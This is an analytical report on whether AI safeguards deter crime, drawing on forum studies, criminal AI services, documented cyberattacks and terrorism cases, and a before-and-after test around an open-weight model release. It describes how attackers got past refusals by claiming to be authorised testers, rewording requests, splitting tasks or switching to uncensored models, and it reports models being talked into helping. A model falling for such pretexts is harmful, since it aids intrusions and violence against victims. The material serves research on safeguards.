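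At least 201 machines, about one in 900, had standing instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. This is a lower limit because the researchers could read only some machines' instructions, and an abliterated model can ignore safeguards without such instructions. According to a Reuters report in Carrier Management, the instructions were visible for roughly a quarter of the models, and 7.5 per cent of the visible ones could enable harm. These included instructions connected with hacking, fraud, harassment and the theft of personal data.

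The scan shows how people had set up their models, not what they asked them. An instruction to help with hacking could come from a criminal or from a company testing its own defences. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, the company behind SentinelLABS, told Reuters that some of the use was legitimate and some "obviously criminal". The sample is also likely to underrepresent careful criminals, who have good reason not to leave a server open.

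The owner of an exposed machine may not be the person misusing it. SentinelLABS warns that strangers can send requests to these machines anonymously and for free, while the owner pays for the electricity. An investigator who traced a fraudulent message to such a machine might find a hobbyist who knew nothing about the message. The researchers could not determine what kind of network up to a fifth of the machines were on.

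### What a criminal's choice would imply

When criminals have access to both closed models and uncensored open-weight ones, their choice gives some evidence about the effect of safeguards. Someone who cared only about ability would use the best closed model, so researchers can ask why some criminals don't.

| What the criminal does | What it suggests about safeguards | What else could explain it |
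|---|---|---|
| Uses a closed model in the ordinary way | They don't obstruct this kind of request | The criminal hasn't yet asked for anything openly harmful |
| Pays or works to get round a closed model's safeguards | They impose a cost, but don't stop this person | The seller also offers a discount |
| Settles for a weaker uncensored model | They deny this person better help | Privacy, price or reliability |
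| Uses no AI | They may have put this person off | Existing tools are good enough |

The fact that people pay to get around safeguards shows that safeguards are an obstacle, but not that they are a large enough obstacle to matter. A price of fifty dollars a month might discourage a teenager but would be trivial to a gang that steals thousands of dollars a day. Sales also include only people whom the safeguards failed to stop, not those who gave up after a refusal. A busy market in workarounds could therefore exist whether safeguards stop most people or hardly anyone.

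### What criminals write about AI

The largest study of criminals' conversations is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* by Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026). They searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels and found 97,895 AI-related threads from between November 2022 and December 2025. They read more than 3,000 of these closely and later added material up to July 2026.

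Forum users were at first excited about AI services advertised as criminal tools, but few described any success with them, and the talk declined after early 2024. Discussion moved to jailbreaking mainstream models. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks had become hard to find and usually worked for no more than a week. Some turned to open-weight models on their own machines, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found these models slower and much less useful. Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards make it harder for beginners to use AI for crime on a large scale.

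The main change in 2026 was that forum users began adopting Claude, a closed model, in large numbers from January, although it had been among the strictest models in laboratory tests. They used it overwhelmingly for general programming connected with illegal businesses, and seldom for writing attacks. These programming requests look the same as those of honest programmers, so refusals rarely get in the way, and better refusal training is unlikely to prevent much of this use. Account bans might, if the provider can work out from other evidence who the customer is.

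Claude spread through the forums just after the production of uncensored models jumped. If a shortage of such models had been limiting cybercrime, one might have expected them to dominate the discussions of early 2026. But uncensored models had been plentiful for years, and several hundred more small ones each month gave criminals little they didn't already have. The episode is weaker evidence of what a highly capable uncensored model would do.

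Hughes and colleagues also found that beginners got little from AI because they could not tell when its code was wrong, and that most cybercriminals could rely on ready-made scripts. For these crimes, at least, safeguards were often not the limiting factor.

A smaller study, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026), examined 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Sixty-one threads named legal AI products. ChatGPT appeared in 32, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12, Grok in 11 and Llama in 6. Compared with surveys of technology workers, the threads mentioned Microsoft's and Google's products less often, and DeepSeek, Grok and Llama more often. This is some evidence that criminals favour models they think are less restricted.

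Mentions of a model don't measure its use, however. Someone who names ChatGPT may be complaining about it, and someone who names DeepSeek may be using the company's own monitored service rather than a private copy. Posters who favoured open-weight models mentioned fewer restrictions and freedom from monitoring. Several believed that OpenAI and Anthropic pass information to the police, and one advised treating every chat as a police interview. Those who favoured closed models said that nothing on a home computer could match the closed models' speed and quality.

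The fear of monitoring matters because monitoring is a service-side safeguard. A jailbreak can defeat refusal training, but it doesn't remove the record of the conversation. If some criminals move to weaker models mainly to avoid being watched, then monitoring has an effect that counting refusals would not reveal.

*What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums*, by the security company ReliaQuest, describes a clearer shift to uncensored open-weight models. Criminals still wanted the best closed models for difficult work, but many now preferred models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral, which were weaker but predictable and private. One Russian-speaking user said that OpenAI's models had long been unusable because of their censorship. ReliaQuest concludes that imperfect safeguards are still worthwhile if they push criminals towards less capable models.

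This seems to conflict with the rush to Claude, but criminals may use a closed model for ordinary programming and an uncensored one for requests that the closed one would refuse. ReliaQuest, which sells protection against these attacks, shows selected posts and gives no counts, so it's hard to say how large the move was.

Forum posts are an imperfect record of what criminals do. Successful criminals have reasons to keep quiet about their methods, and Dupont and colleagues point out that some posters are probably undercover analysts. Forums also attract people who sell things to other criminals, and these sellers exaggerate.

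### Services for criminals who don't want to do it themselves

Many criminals lack the skill or hardware to run a good model, and sellers have offered them ready-made services since 2023. The first systematic study of these services, "Malla" (2024), covered 212 of them and traced them to only eight underlying models. Lin and colleagues, some of whom worked on the study, say the sellers used both jailbroken and uncensored models. The services could write phishing emails, build fake websites and produce code for attacks. The fieldwork dates from 2023, as Hughes and colleagues note, so the study describes much weaker models and safeguards than today's.

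WormGPT, the best-known service, shows how hard it can be to tell which model a service uses. Its advertisements named GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model that predates ChatGPT. But one poster in the threads that Dupont and colleagues read insisted that WormGPT had only passed customers' requests to ChatGPT with a jailbreak attached. Hughes and colleagues report that the unnamed developers of one such service eventually said anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT.

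The original WormGPT closed, but other sellers have reused the name. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in 2025 on research showing that new versions were adapted from existing models. ReliaQuest found one on sale for $15 or $50 a month.

A seller can offer better answers with a jailbroken closed model than with an open-weight one, but the closed model's provider is trying to stop such services. If it fixes the weakness or closes the account, customers lose what they paid for. Using an open-weight model lets the seller keep the service running for as long as the hardware lasts.

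The seller of Luciferus, a service that appeared on a hacking forum in August 2026, presents it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). It costs $35 to $75 a month on the forum and $22 to about $47 on its own website. The seller claims to have a private model with 120 billion parameters, but researchers at the security company Sophos think, with low confidence, that it is a version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. They asked the cheapest version of the service for simple malware and received code, but did not run it.

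The price of Luciferus is a poor measure of how much closed models' safeguards hinder criminals, because its customers could download an uncensored version of Qwen for free. They are mostly paying for convenience, and may be overpaying. 10a Labs describes a legal company, Venice.ai, that sells access to an uncensored model for $0.20 per million input tokens. Luciferus's cheapest plan costs $22 a month, which would buy 110 million input tokens from Venice.ai, far more than most people could type. Some customers may be paying for anonymity, and others may not know that cheaper services exist.

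The trade in closed-model accounts is more informative, but only when accounts sell for more than the official price. Dupont and colleagues quote an offer of Google accounts for $80 each, including a subscription that normally cost $250 a month. People may buy those because they are cheap, whatever they think of the safeguards. ReliaQuest found a seller offering accounts from programmes that give vetted security teams less restricted access to closed models. The price started at $140 and rose to $600, supposedly because of high demand, and one forum user claimed to have paid someone else $500. ReliaQuest could not confirm that any of these accounts were real.

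If the sales were genuine, they would be some of the clearest evidence that safeguards matter to criminals. A buyer who pays $600 for such an account could have had an ordinary account for much less or an uncensored model for free. The model on the ordinary account must therefore refuse something the buyer wants, and the uncensored model must do it noticeably worse. In the substitution formula, e is below 1 for that buyer. But the sale also shows that the safeguards have failed, since the buyer gets the stronger model with few restrictions.

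Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could track the prices of some services to see whether safeguards are working. Rising prices for access to closed models would be evidence that workarounds were getting harder to supply. But prices could also rise because the models had become more useful to criminals, so researchers would also need to track the prices of uncensored services. A widening gap between the two sets of prices would be harder to explain by general demand for AI, though it might still reflect a widening gap in the models' abilities.

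A strong open-weight model should lower the prices of workarounds. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reported in June 2026 that users of Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious AI services, jailbreaks or stolen accounts could now use the model to make their own equivalents. The analyst was predicting that criminals would switch more than observing that they had, and Luciferus still found it worthwhile to advertise two months later. Another analyst told Axios that much of the AI-made malware in circulation still wasn't very good.

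### Who else wants a model that never refuses

Most of the visible demand for uncensored models seems to come from people who are not criminals, which makes self-selection harder to allow for. Lin and colleagues recorded the purposes that makers stated for the 11,598 models. Of these, 3,446 (30 per cent) were for erotic or other adult role-play, 2,369 were for adult stories, and only 413 (under 4 per cent) were for offensive cybersecurity. A person who downloads an uncensored model is therefore evidently more likely to want explicit fiction than malware. The categories overlap, however, and a general-purpose model can help with a crime that its maker never mentioned. Some of the sexual uses are also criminal, most seriously those involving children.

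Security staff need models that will discuss attacks without objecting, and WYSU mentions that police might use them to simulate terrorist plots. Other users object to refusals on principle. Weidmann told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. The same report describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives, and a cybercrime forum user who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls. These are anecdotes, and nobody knows how many users of each kind there are.

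Novelists, hobbyists and security staff who use uncensored models lower the number of harmful acts per user, which could hide a real effect of safeguards. Criminals who seek out these models distort the comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose that safeguards halve a malicious person's chance of success, and that malicious people make up 1 per cent of the users of both safeguarded and uncensored models. The uncensored models would then have twice as many incidents per user. If enough harmless hobbyists joined to double the number of people using uncensored models, the two rates would be equal and the figures would show no effect from safeguards.

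Dividing by the number of malicious users would exclude the hobbyists but wouldn't account for differences among the criminals. Running a large model at home takes money and skill, so criminals who do it may be unusually capable, while those who subscribe to Luciferus may be unusually inexperienced. The forum evidence also suggests that skilled programmers gain the most from closed models. So it isn't clear which group of criminals would do more harm if both had the same model.

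Lin and colleagues found 52 websites using uncensored models, 37 of which also offered closed models or open-weight ones with safeguards. Because customers of those 37 can choose between both kinds of model on the same site, the operators could measure how often a customer responds to a refusal by rephrasing the request, switching to the uncensored model or leaving. Most of these sites are for erotic role-play, so the results might not apply to fraud or hacking.

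## Documented crimes and attacks in which a model was identified

A criminal case can link a particular model to a particular victim, unlike download counts and forum posts. A case is useful for comparing open and closed models only if the person meant to cause harm and there is some evidence of which model they used. Few public cases meet both conditions, and most of the best-known ones involve closed models. Whether this pattern is evidence about safeguards depends on how investigators identified the models.

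### Break-ins with closed models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service and concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' networks. The group had roughly 30 targets, according to Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025). The company's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes people doing little beyond supervising while software directed Claude through the stages of an intrusion, from scouting a network to copying its data. The software adjusted each request based on the results of earlier ones.

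Anthropic worked this out partly from the number and pace of the requests. The victims would have struggled to do the same, because a break-in can look much the same from inside a network whether a person or a model is choosing the commands. A month before it detected the espionage, Anthropic had reported on a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Anthropic also found that case through its own monitoring.

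The most detailed record of a crime committed with closed models exists because a careless attacker kept his files on a server he had broken into and was using for further attacks. The server's owner noticed, copied the files and gave them to the malware researchers at OALABS. Their report, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, describes more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, including the attacker's prompts and the models' written reasoning. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5, and sometimes GPT-5.2-Codex. The files document breaches of at least 14 companies.

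The safeguards flagged ten policy violations in all those sessions, nine from Claude and one from Codex. The attacker presented his work as an authorised security test and usually got past refusals by rewording his requests. Most of the refusals came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). His story was least believable at that point, because a genuine security test doesn't involve profiting from stolen data. He eventually got a list of suggestions, but the logs don't show whether he earned anything.

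Safeguards blocked almost none of this attacker's attempts. The models also seem to have made a real difference to what he could do. His instructions were often as vague as "recon this", and Claude found the weaknesses, wrote the attack code and collected the data. But he may not have needed closed models. OALABS thinks a less restricted model such as Kimi could probably have done the same work, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro had matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks in AISI's cyber tests.

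The case also shows that provider logs are good evidence of which model someone used but weaker evidence of who that person was. The attacker, who had not signed up for Claude, broke into a software developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied the developer's whole installation to his own machine. For a time both used it. An investigator who started from the account would have found the developer first. OALABS identified a likely culprit, a young man in Addis Ababa, largely because he had asked Claude to edit a CV with his full name on it.

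### Break-ins with open-weight models

The first well-known case involving an open-weight model is LameHug, malware that Ukraine's government computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported in July 2025. It reached Ukrainian officials as an email attachment. LameHug contained plain-English descriptions of tasks, which it sent to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model returned commands for the victim's computer, whereas ordinary malware already contains the commands it will run. CERT-UA linked LameHug, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

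Analysts could identify the model because LameHug's code contained its name and that of Hugging Face, the service that hosted it. If someone had used the same model on their own computer to write ordinary malware, the finished program would not have shown which model was used. LameHug is also poor evidence about safeguards because its requests were routine, such as listing a computer's details and copying documents, and a model with safeguards might well have answered them.

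PromptLock, which at first looked like a second case, was a research prototype built at New York University. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found ransomware, malware that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, which used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b to write its attack code. The NYU researchers then explained that the program was theirs and that they had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files. It had no victims, and they chose an open-weight model to suit their research, so the choice isn't evidence of what criminals prefer. There are so few open-weight cases that including PromptLock would noticeably distort any comparison. Incidents in which AI agents escape from a company's own tests should also be left out, because nobody set out to commit a crime.

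A better-documented case came from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. In May 2026 a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai used DeepSeek, through an open-source agent program called Hermes, to choose targets and attack them without further instructions. When a first attack failed, the agent surveyed ten families of software, picked a more promising flaw, downloaded public attack code and began looking for vulnerable machines. It sampled about 100 of 25,209 candidates in China and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed to break into any of them because the attack needed a web form open to anyone, and theirs required a login.

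The same hacker did succeed with attacks he ran by hand. Unit 42 confirmed that he had taken data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. A closed model may have helped him. He had given Codex full access to the folders where he developed attacks, and Unit 42 thinks the overlap between those folders and the successful attacks is notable. But he had turned off the storage of Codex's responses, so no chat logs were left to show what it did, and only OpenAI could know whether it helped. His use of an open-weight model, by contrast, is well documented.

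Unit 42 infers that safeguards probably pushed the hacker towards DeepSeek. OpenAI confirmed that its systems had refused requests that broke its rules, then flagged and disabled an account it believes was his. This is direct evidence that service-side safeguards obstructed a real attacker, but it is less clear that they determined his choice of DeepSeek. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells its services in China, so he reached their tools through a third-party proxy, whereas he could use DeepSeek directly. His Claude Code session history contains little more than connection tests, so he seems to have dropped it before its refusals could matter much.

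He used DeepSeek through the company's own service rather than on his own computer, so DeepSeek could in principle have logged his requests and closed his account. LameHug also depended on a hosting company. Both cases involve open-weight models, but in each a provider still had some control over access to the model.

Some attackers use open-weight and closed models in the same attack. Deepwatch, another security company, describes a suspected state-linked intrusion in which the attackers used DeepSeek to analyse targets and rewrite failed attack code, and Claude Code to carry out the commands. They got Claude to comply by posing as authorised testers. Counting this intrusion under only one model would be misleading, because the attackers gave each model the work it was less likely to refuse or better able to do.

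### What attackers' own logs contain

Researchers at Cisco, the network equipment company, have gathered logs from many attackers. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* explains that programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save the user's prompts on the machine where they run, and that criminals often forget to delete them. Cisco, rather than an AI provider, gathered these logs, so they offer a partly independent check on what the providers report.

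Most of the attackers did not need sophisticated techniques to get what they wanted from models with safeguards. They claimed to own the target or to be taking part in a competition or bug bounty programme, and the model usually accepted the claim. One man was sending bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model first described his plan as close to phishing, but reversed that judgement after he claimed the addresses came from his former customers. Others split an attack into pieces that each looked harmless.

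Refusals were inconsistent. The model refused to help one operator, who seems to have been a junior security tester, run a particular attack on a live website or create a form for stealing passwords. In other sessions he said that a site was his own, and the model built a password-guessing tool that tried about 1.9 million passwords without success.

Two of the cases are especially useful because they show what attackers did after a refusal. A Spanish-speaking operator wanted to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. The guarded model refused, and he spent a long time trying to persuade it before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. His agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal. The safeguards only delayed him, and the uncensored model was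 good enough for his purpose.

The other operator was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model helped at first, then began to object as it became obvious that he controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions belonging to other people. As far as the recovered logs show, he kept arguing with it instead of switching to another model. He already had a basic version of the tool by then, so the refusals came too late to stop him from getting it. They probably made it harder to improve, though, because he understood little of the code and needed help with every fault. Two people are far too few to estimate how often blocked attackers switch models, but logs like these are the right kind of evidence.

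The logs also show how investigators could connect AI to a crime too readily if they checked only whether a suspect used it. One Turkish-speaking operator had taken over file-sharing programs on strangers' computers and was using them to mine cryptocurrency, with as many as 582 machines connected at a time. There were AI conversations throughout his servers, but none concerned creating or installing the mining software, so Cisco Talos could not say that AI had helped with that part.

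The following table lists the cyber cases in which it is clear how the model came to light.

| Case | Model | How the attacker reached it | How investigators identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage against about 30 targets | Claude | Anthropic's service | Provider's records |
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations | Claude | Anthropic's service | Provider's records |
| Breaches of at least 14 companies | Claude and GPT-5.2-Codex | Closed services, partly through a stolen installation | Logs on a hijacked server |
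| LameHug | Qwen | Hugging Face's hosting service | Code in the malware |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | Mainly DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own service | Files the agent exposed |
| Attacks on Telegram applications | A guarded model, then an uncensored one | Unknown | The attacker's own files |

In none of these cases did investigators establish that the attacker ran a model on a computer of his own.

### Why local models are harder to identify

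The kinds of evidence that identified these models are not equally available for every way of using one.

| Evidence | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Open-weight model on the attacker's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's record of requests | Usually | If the host keeps one | None |
| Account and payment records | Yes | Usually | None for the model |
| Files on the attacker's device | Often | Often | Depends on the software |
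| Model named in malware | Only if the malware calls it | Only if the malware calls it | Rarely |
| Confession or testimony | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Running a model locally can still leave evidence on disk. Many programs for running models save the conversations, and the model itself is a file of several gigabytes that an examiner would notice. Agent programs keep logs whichever model they use. Unit 42 learned about the hacker in Zhuhai because his agent, following an instruction he had sent by Telegram, exposed his entire home directory on the internet, as it would have with a local model.

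More importantly, a provider that notices suspicious requests can start an investigation before anyone has a suspect, and sometimes before there is a victim. With a local model, no provider can notice the requests. Files on a device are useful only after someone has obtained the device, which usually means that the police already suspect its owner or that the owner has made a mistake. The owner can also encrypt or delete those files, but could not delete a provider's copy.

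Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, who study terrorism, searched a chat server used by supporters of the Islamic State. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, they report that one supporter recommended local models because users could ask them anything without fear that OpenAI or another company would report them to the authorities. Another said that he had used one to write code and that the result was flawless. Neither statement is evidence of an attack. But if such people did carry one out, it would be among the least likely to appear on a list of cases with an identified model.

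### Terrorism and mass violence

Tech Against Terrorism, which runs the terrorism benchmark, keeps a tracker of publicly known plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help to terrorists, other violent extremists or people planning mass violence. Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation, reports that the tracker covers more than 30 cases, at least 11 AI tools and more than 70 deaths. The deaths are of people killed in attacks linked to AI, some of whom might have been killed even if the attacker had not had it. Legal cases come months or years after the events, so the tracker is better evidence about the models of 2024 and 2025 than about those of late 2026.

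The totals do not separate open-weight tools from closed ones, but the well-known cases mostly involve ChatGPT. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said the suspect had earlier used ChatGPT to describe scenarios involving gun violence. According to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers*, the company's systems had flagged the conversations and the company had banned the account but not told the police. According to a press account listed by the database, the conversations raised alarm in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, and staff debated whether to contact law enforcement.

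The monitoring in that case found what it was meant to find, but the next step failed. A ban alone did not prevent the violence, and no one can tell whether a report to the police would have. With a local model, there would have been no alert to act on, and the public probably would not have learned that AI had played any part.

Other cases became known through the courts. Families of people shot at Florida State University are suing OpenAI, and the OECD's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Aided Florida Mass Shooter* (2026) summarises their allegation that ChatGPT advised the attacker on weapons, timing, and how to increase casualties and media attention. In Israel, prosecutors charged a teenager from Tira with an attempted attack on a police station in March 2025. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the case because the indictment stated that he had consulted ChatGPT.

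In April 2025, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found ChatGPT conversations containing violent fantasies and questions about making and storing explosives, but no imminent plot. The model he used is therefore known, but there was no attack in which it could have made a difference.

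GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, includes a January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas among the cases in which generative AI helped with planning. Las Vegas police identified the tool as ChatGPT. The man who died in the explosion was a serving US special forces soldier, who presumably already knew a good deal about explosives. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* mentions another attack, in Pirkkala, Finland, but says only that AI may have played a part in planning it.

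Among organised groups, Boko Haram is the best-studied case. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that former members told the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, and Meta AI ran on Meta's open-weight Llama models for much of the period. But the former members described accounts and paid subscriptions, which suggests that they used all six tools through their providers. There is no sign that anyone in these cases ran the DeepSeek or Llama models privately. The tracker counts at least 11 tools, so those not named in these cases could include uncensored models.

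Refusals did not stop Boko Haram from using AI. Both of its factions set up AI units, and foreign jihadists trained selected commanders to get around restrictions. If a provider blocked an account, the unit switched to another. Some of the help would have been hard for any safeguard to catch. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, one faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film. Most filters would not flag a question about jumping a motorcycle.

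Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and with the decision to send 20 fighters where they had once sent 200. Juelich did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026, and the training that the former members described took place between 2023 and 2025, so much of their experience was with older safeguards. Their memories also could not be checked against logs, and someone who used several chatbots in a camp may remember the famous names best.

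The clearest public claim about an unguarded model comes from a pro-ISIS chat room, on the same kind of chat server that Broekaert and Clarke studied. In January 2026 a user posted what he said was a conversation with a platform called Uncensored AI about the quantity of explosives needed to destroy a New York skyscraper. Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online* reports that he also claimed the paid version would explain how to make any explosive. The project's researchers asked the free version for instructions and did not get them. They could not verify the conversation, and nobody has named the model behind the platform. The user noted that the main explosive would be impossible to make in the amount required. The post is evidence that a terrorist sympathiser was interested in an unguarded model, but not that the model helped him.

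The evidence on drones has a similar gap. Broekaert and Clarke cite two analysts who think JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, may already be using open-source AI to modify its drones. The analysts inferred this from what the drones can do, but JNIM could have acquired those capabilities in other ways.

Broekaert and Clarke are sceptical of the more alarming accounts of AI and terrorism. They think AI has so far sped up existing work such as translation and propaganda, but has changed little about how terrorists operate. They note that the small number of documented plots doesn't prove such plots are rare, because many foiled plots never become public. They also say that when terrorists adopt a technology, clumsy experiments usually come first and a sharp rise in effective use follows. If so, the lack of confirmed attacks planned with local models could mean that terrorists are still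 at an early stage with them. Broekaert and Webber's database of plots, described in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), shows a notable rise in AI use during that year, mostly among people who turned to freely available AI products.

### Three readings of the imbalance

Most cases in which a model was identified involve closed models with safeguards. This could be because safeguards fail, because closed models have far more users, or because investigators rarely see misuse of other models.

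There is good evidence that safeguards often fail against people who lie about their purpose and try again. The attacker with 14 victims did this, as did most of those whose logs Cisco Talos recovered, and Boko Haram trained people to do it. However, a list of crimes leaves out people who gave up after a refusal, so these cases can't show how often safeguards succeed. Safeguard failure alone wouldn't explain the imbalance either, because if safeguards made no difference, crimes would be divided among models roughly according to how many malicious people used each one and how capable it was.

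The number of users is therefore an important part of the explanation, particularly for violence. The suspects in Vienna and Tira were teenagers, and ChatGPT is the chatbot a teenager is most likely to have already. Committed extremists seem to like it too. The German broadcaster DW reports that researchers have seen them sharing prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, although they could have downloaded an uncensored model for free. Shared accounts also make users harder to count. In Boko Haram, ordinary fighters passed questions up to the AI unit, so a handful of accounts may have served hundreds of people.

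A difference in detection can produce the same record of cases as a difference in popularity. Suppose that all malicious users are equally harmful. If closed models have ten times as many of these users as open-weight models, and investigators identify every model equally well, about 27 of 30 known cases would involve closed models. The proportion would be the same if both kinds had equal numbers of malicious users but investigators were ten times as likely to identify a closed model. A longer list of cases would not show which explanation is right, because the expected proportion is the same under both.

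Separating the cases by how they were discovered helps test whether monitoring by providers causes the imbalance. If it does, the imbalance should shrink when the cases that providers found are set aside. In the table of cyber cases, that leaves four, of which one involved closed models, two mainly involved open-weight models, and one involved both. Among the violent cases, setting aside Tumbler Ridge leaves the pattern unchanged, since police, prosecutors and former fighters also named ChatGPT far more often than anything else.

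This suggests that monitoring explains much of the imbalance in cybercrime, while popularity explains more of it in violence. This is tentative because there are only four cases, and security companies choose which ones to publish. In 2026, an attack run by a Chinese open-weight model was more newsworthy than another misuse of ChatGPT. Cisco Talos collected a larger group of logs that providers had not found, and most came from guarded models. But the researchers were looking for files that popular commercial tools leave behind, so this sample is also biased.

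### Examining seized devices

A fairer sample would start from the offenders instead of the models. Police could examine every computer and phone seized over a year in one type of case, such as online fraud arrests, whether or not anyone suspected that AI was involved. They would search each device in the same way for chatbot histories, agent logs, downloaded models and the programs that run them, and record which model, if any, the owner used for the crime itself, and when.

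The three readings predict different results. If closed models dominate the known cases because they are popular, local models should be about as rare on offenders' devices as on those of similar people who have not been arrested. If closed models dominate because only they are monitored, local models should be much more common on offenders' devices than in published cases. If safeguards fail, the chat histories should contain refusals soon followed by the help the person wanted. Histories that end at a refusal would suggest that safeguards work, unless the device also holds an uncensored model that the owner began using the same week.

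Such a study could be useful without being very large. If one offender in 20 used a local model, a random sample of 60 offenders' devices would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one used this way. Examiners would first have to measure how often their search misses a model. Colleagues could prepare test devices by running various models on them and deleting some of the files, and the examiners could then check how often the search identified the right model. Without that step, a low count of local models could again reflect poor detection.

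Even then, the sample would contain only people who had been caught. Careful offenders are probably harder to arrest and more likely to use a local model on an encrypted disk, so the study would underestimate local use. It would be easier to collect enough fraud cases than enough terrorism cases, but the results might not apply to terrorists. Forensic laboratories would also have to keep logs of failed and abandoned requests, which prosecutors have little reason to want. Those requests are the best available evidence of people whom safeguards delayed or discouraged.

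## The release of GLM-5.3 as a before-and-after test

Researchers can estimate how much crime an unguarded model adds by comparing total harm before and after a capable open-weight model is released. Individual cases cannot show this, because investigators seldom learn which model an attacker used. The best candidate for this comparison so far is GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, it was almost as good at building attacks on software as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

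### How the model became public

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as strikingly capable at computer security. Anthropic gave the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, so they could repair important software before criminals had a similar model.

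Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that selected security partners tested the model during the delay, while paying customers could use it through Z.ai's service. A researcher at Concordia AI, which has written risk guidance with Z.ai, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as the reason for such a delay.

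*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training was certain to be included when people downloaded the weights, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what those people did with the model.

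| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts access |
| June 16 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 |
| August 14 | Z.ai offers GLM-5.3 as a service |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights, and altered copies follow within days |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment |
| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its analysis |
| October 21–22 | The worst days of "Black October" |
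| About November 4 | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, without changing the model's design. The two models need much the same hardware and come from the same developer, so the main change for criminals in late August was in what the model could do. Few other pairs of releases separate capability from other factors this clearly.

### What GLM-5.3 could do

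Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test that uses known Chrome flaws, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute found the new model more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent), a difference small enough to be chance. On a separate set of 100 tasks that required taking full control of open-source programs, GLM-5.3 scored 4 per cent and Mythos Preview 6 per cent, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Anthropic thinks this shows that GLM-5.3 crossed a threshold. The numbers are small for that conclusion, since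 a model that succeeds 3 per cent of the time would score zero on 100 tasks about one time in 20.

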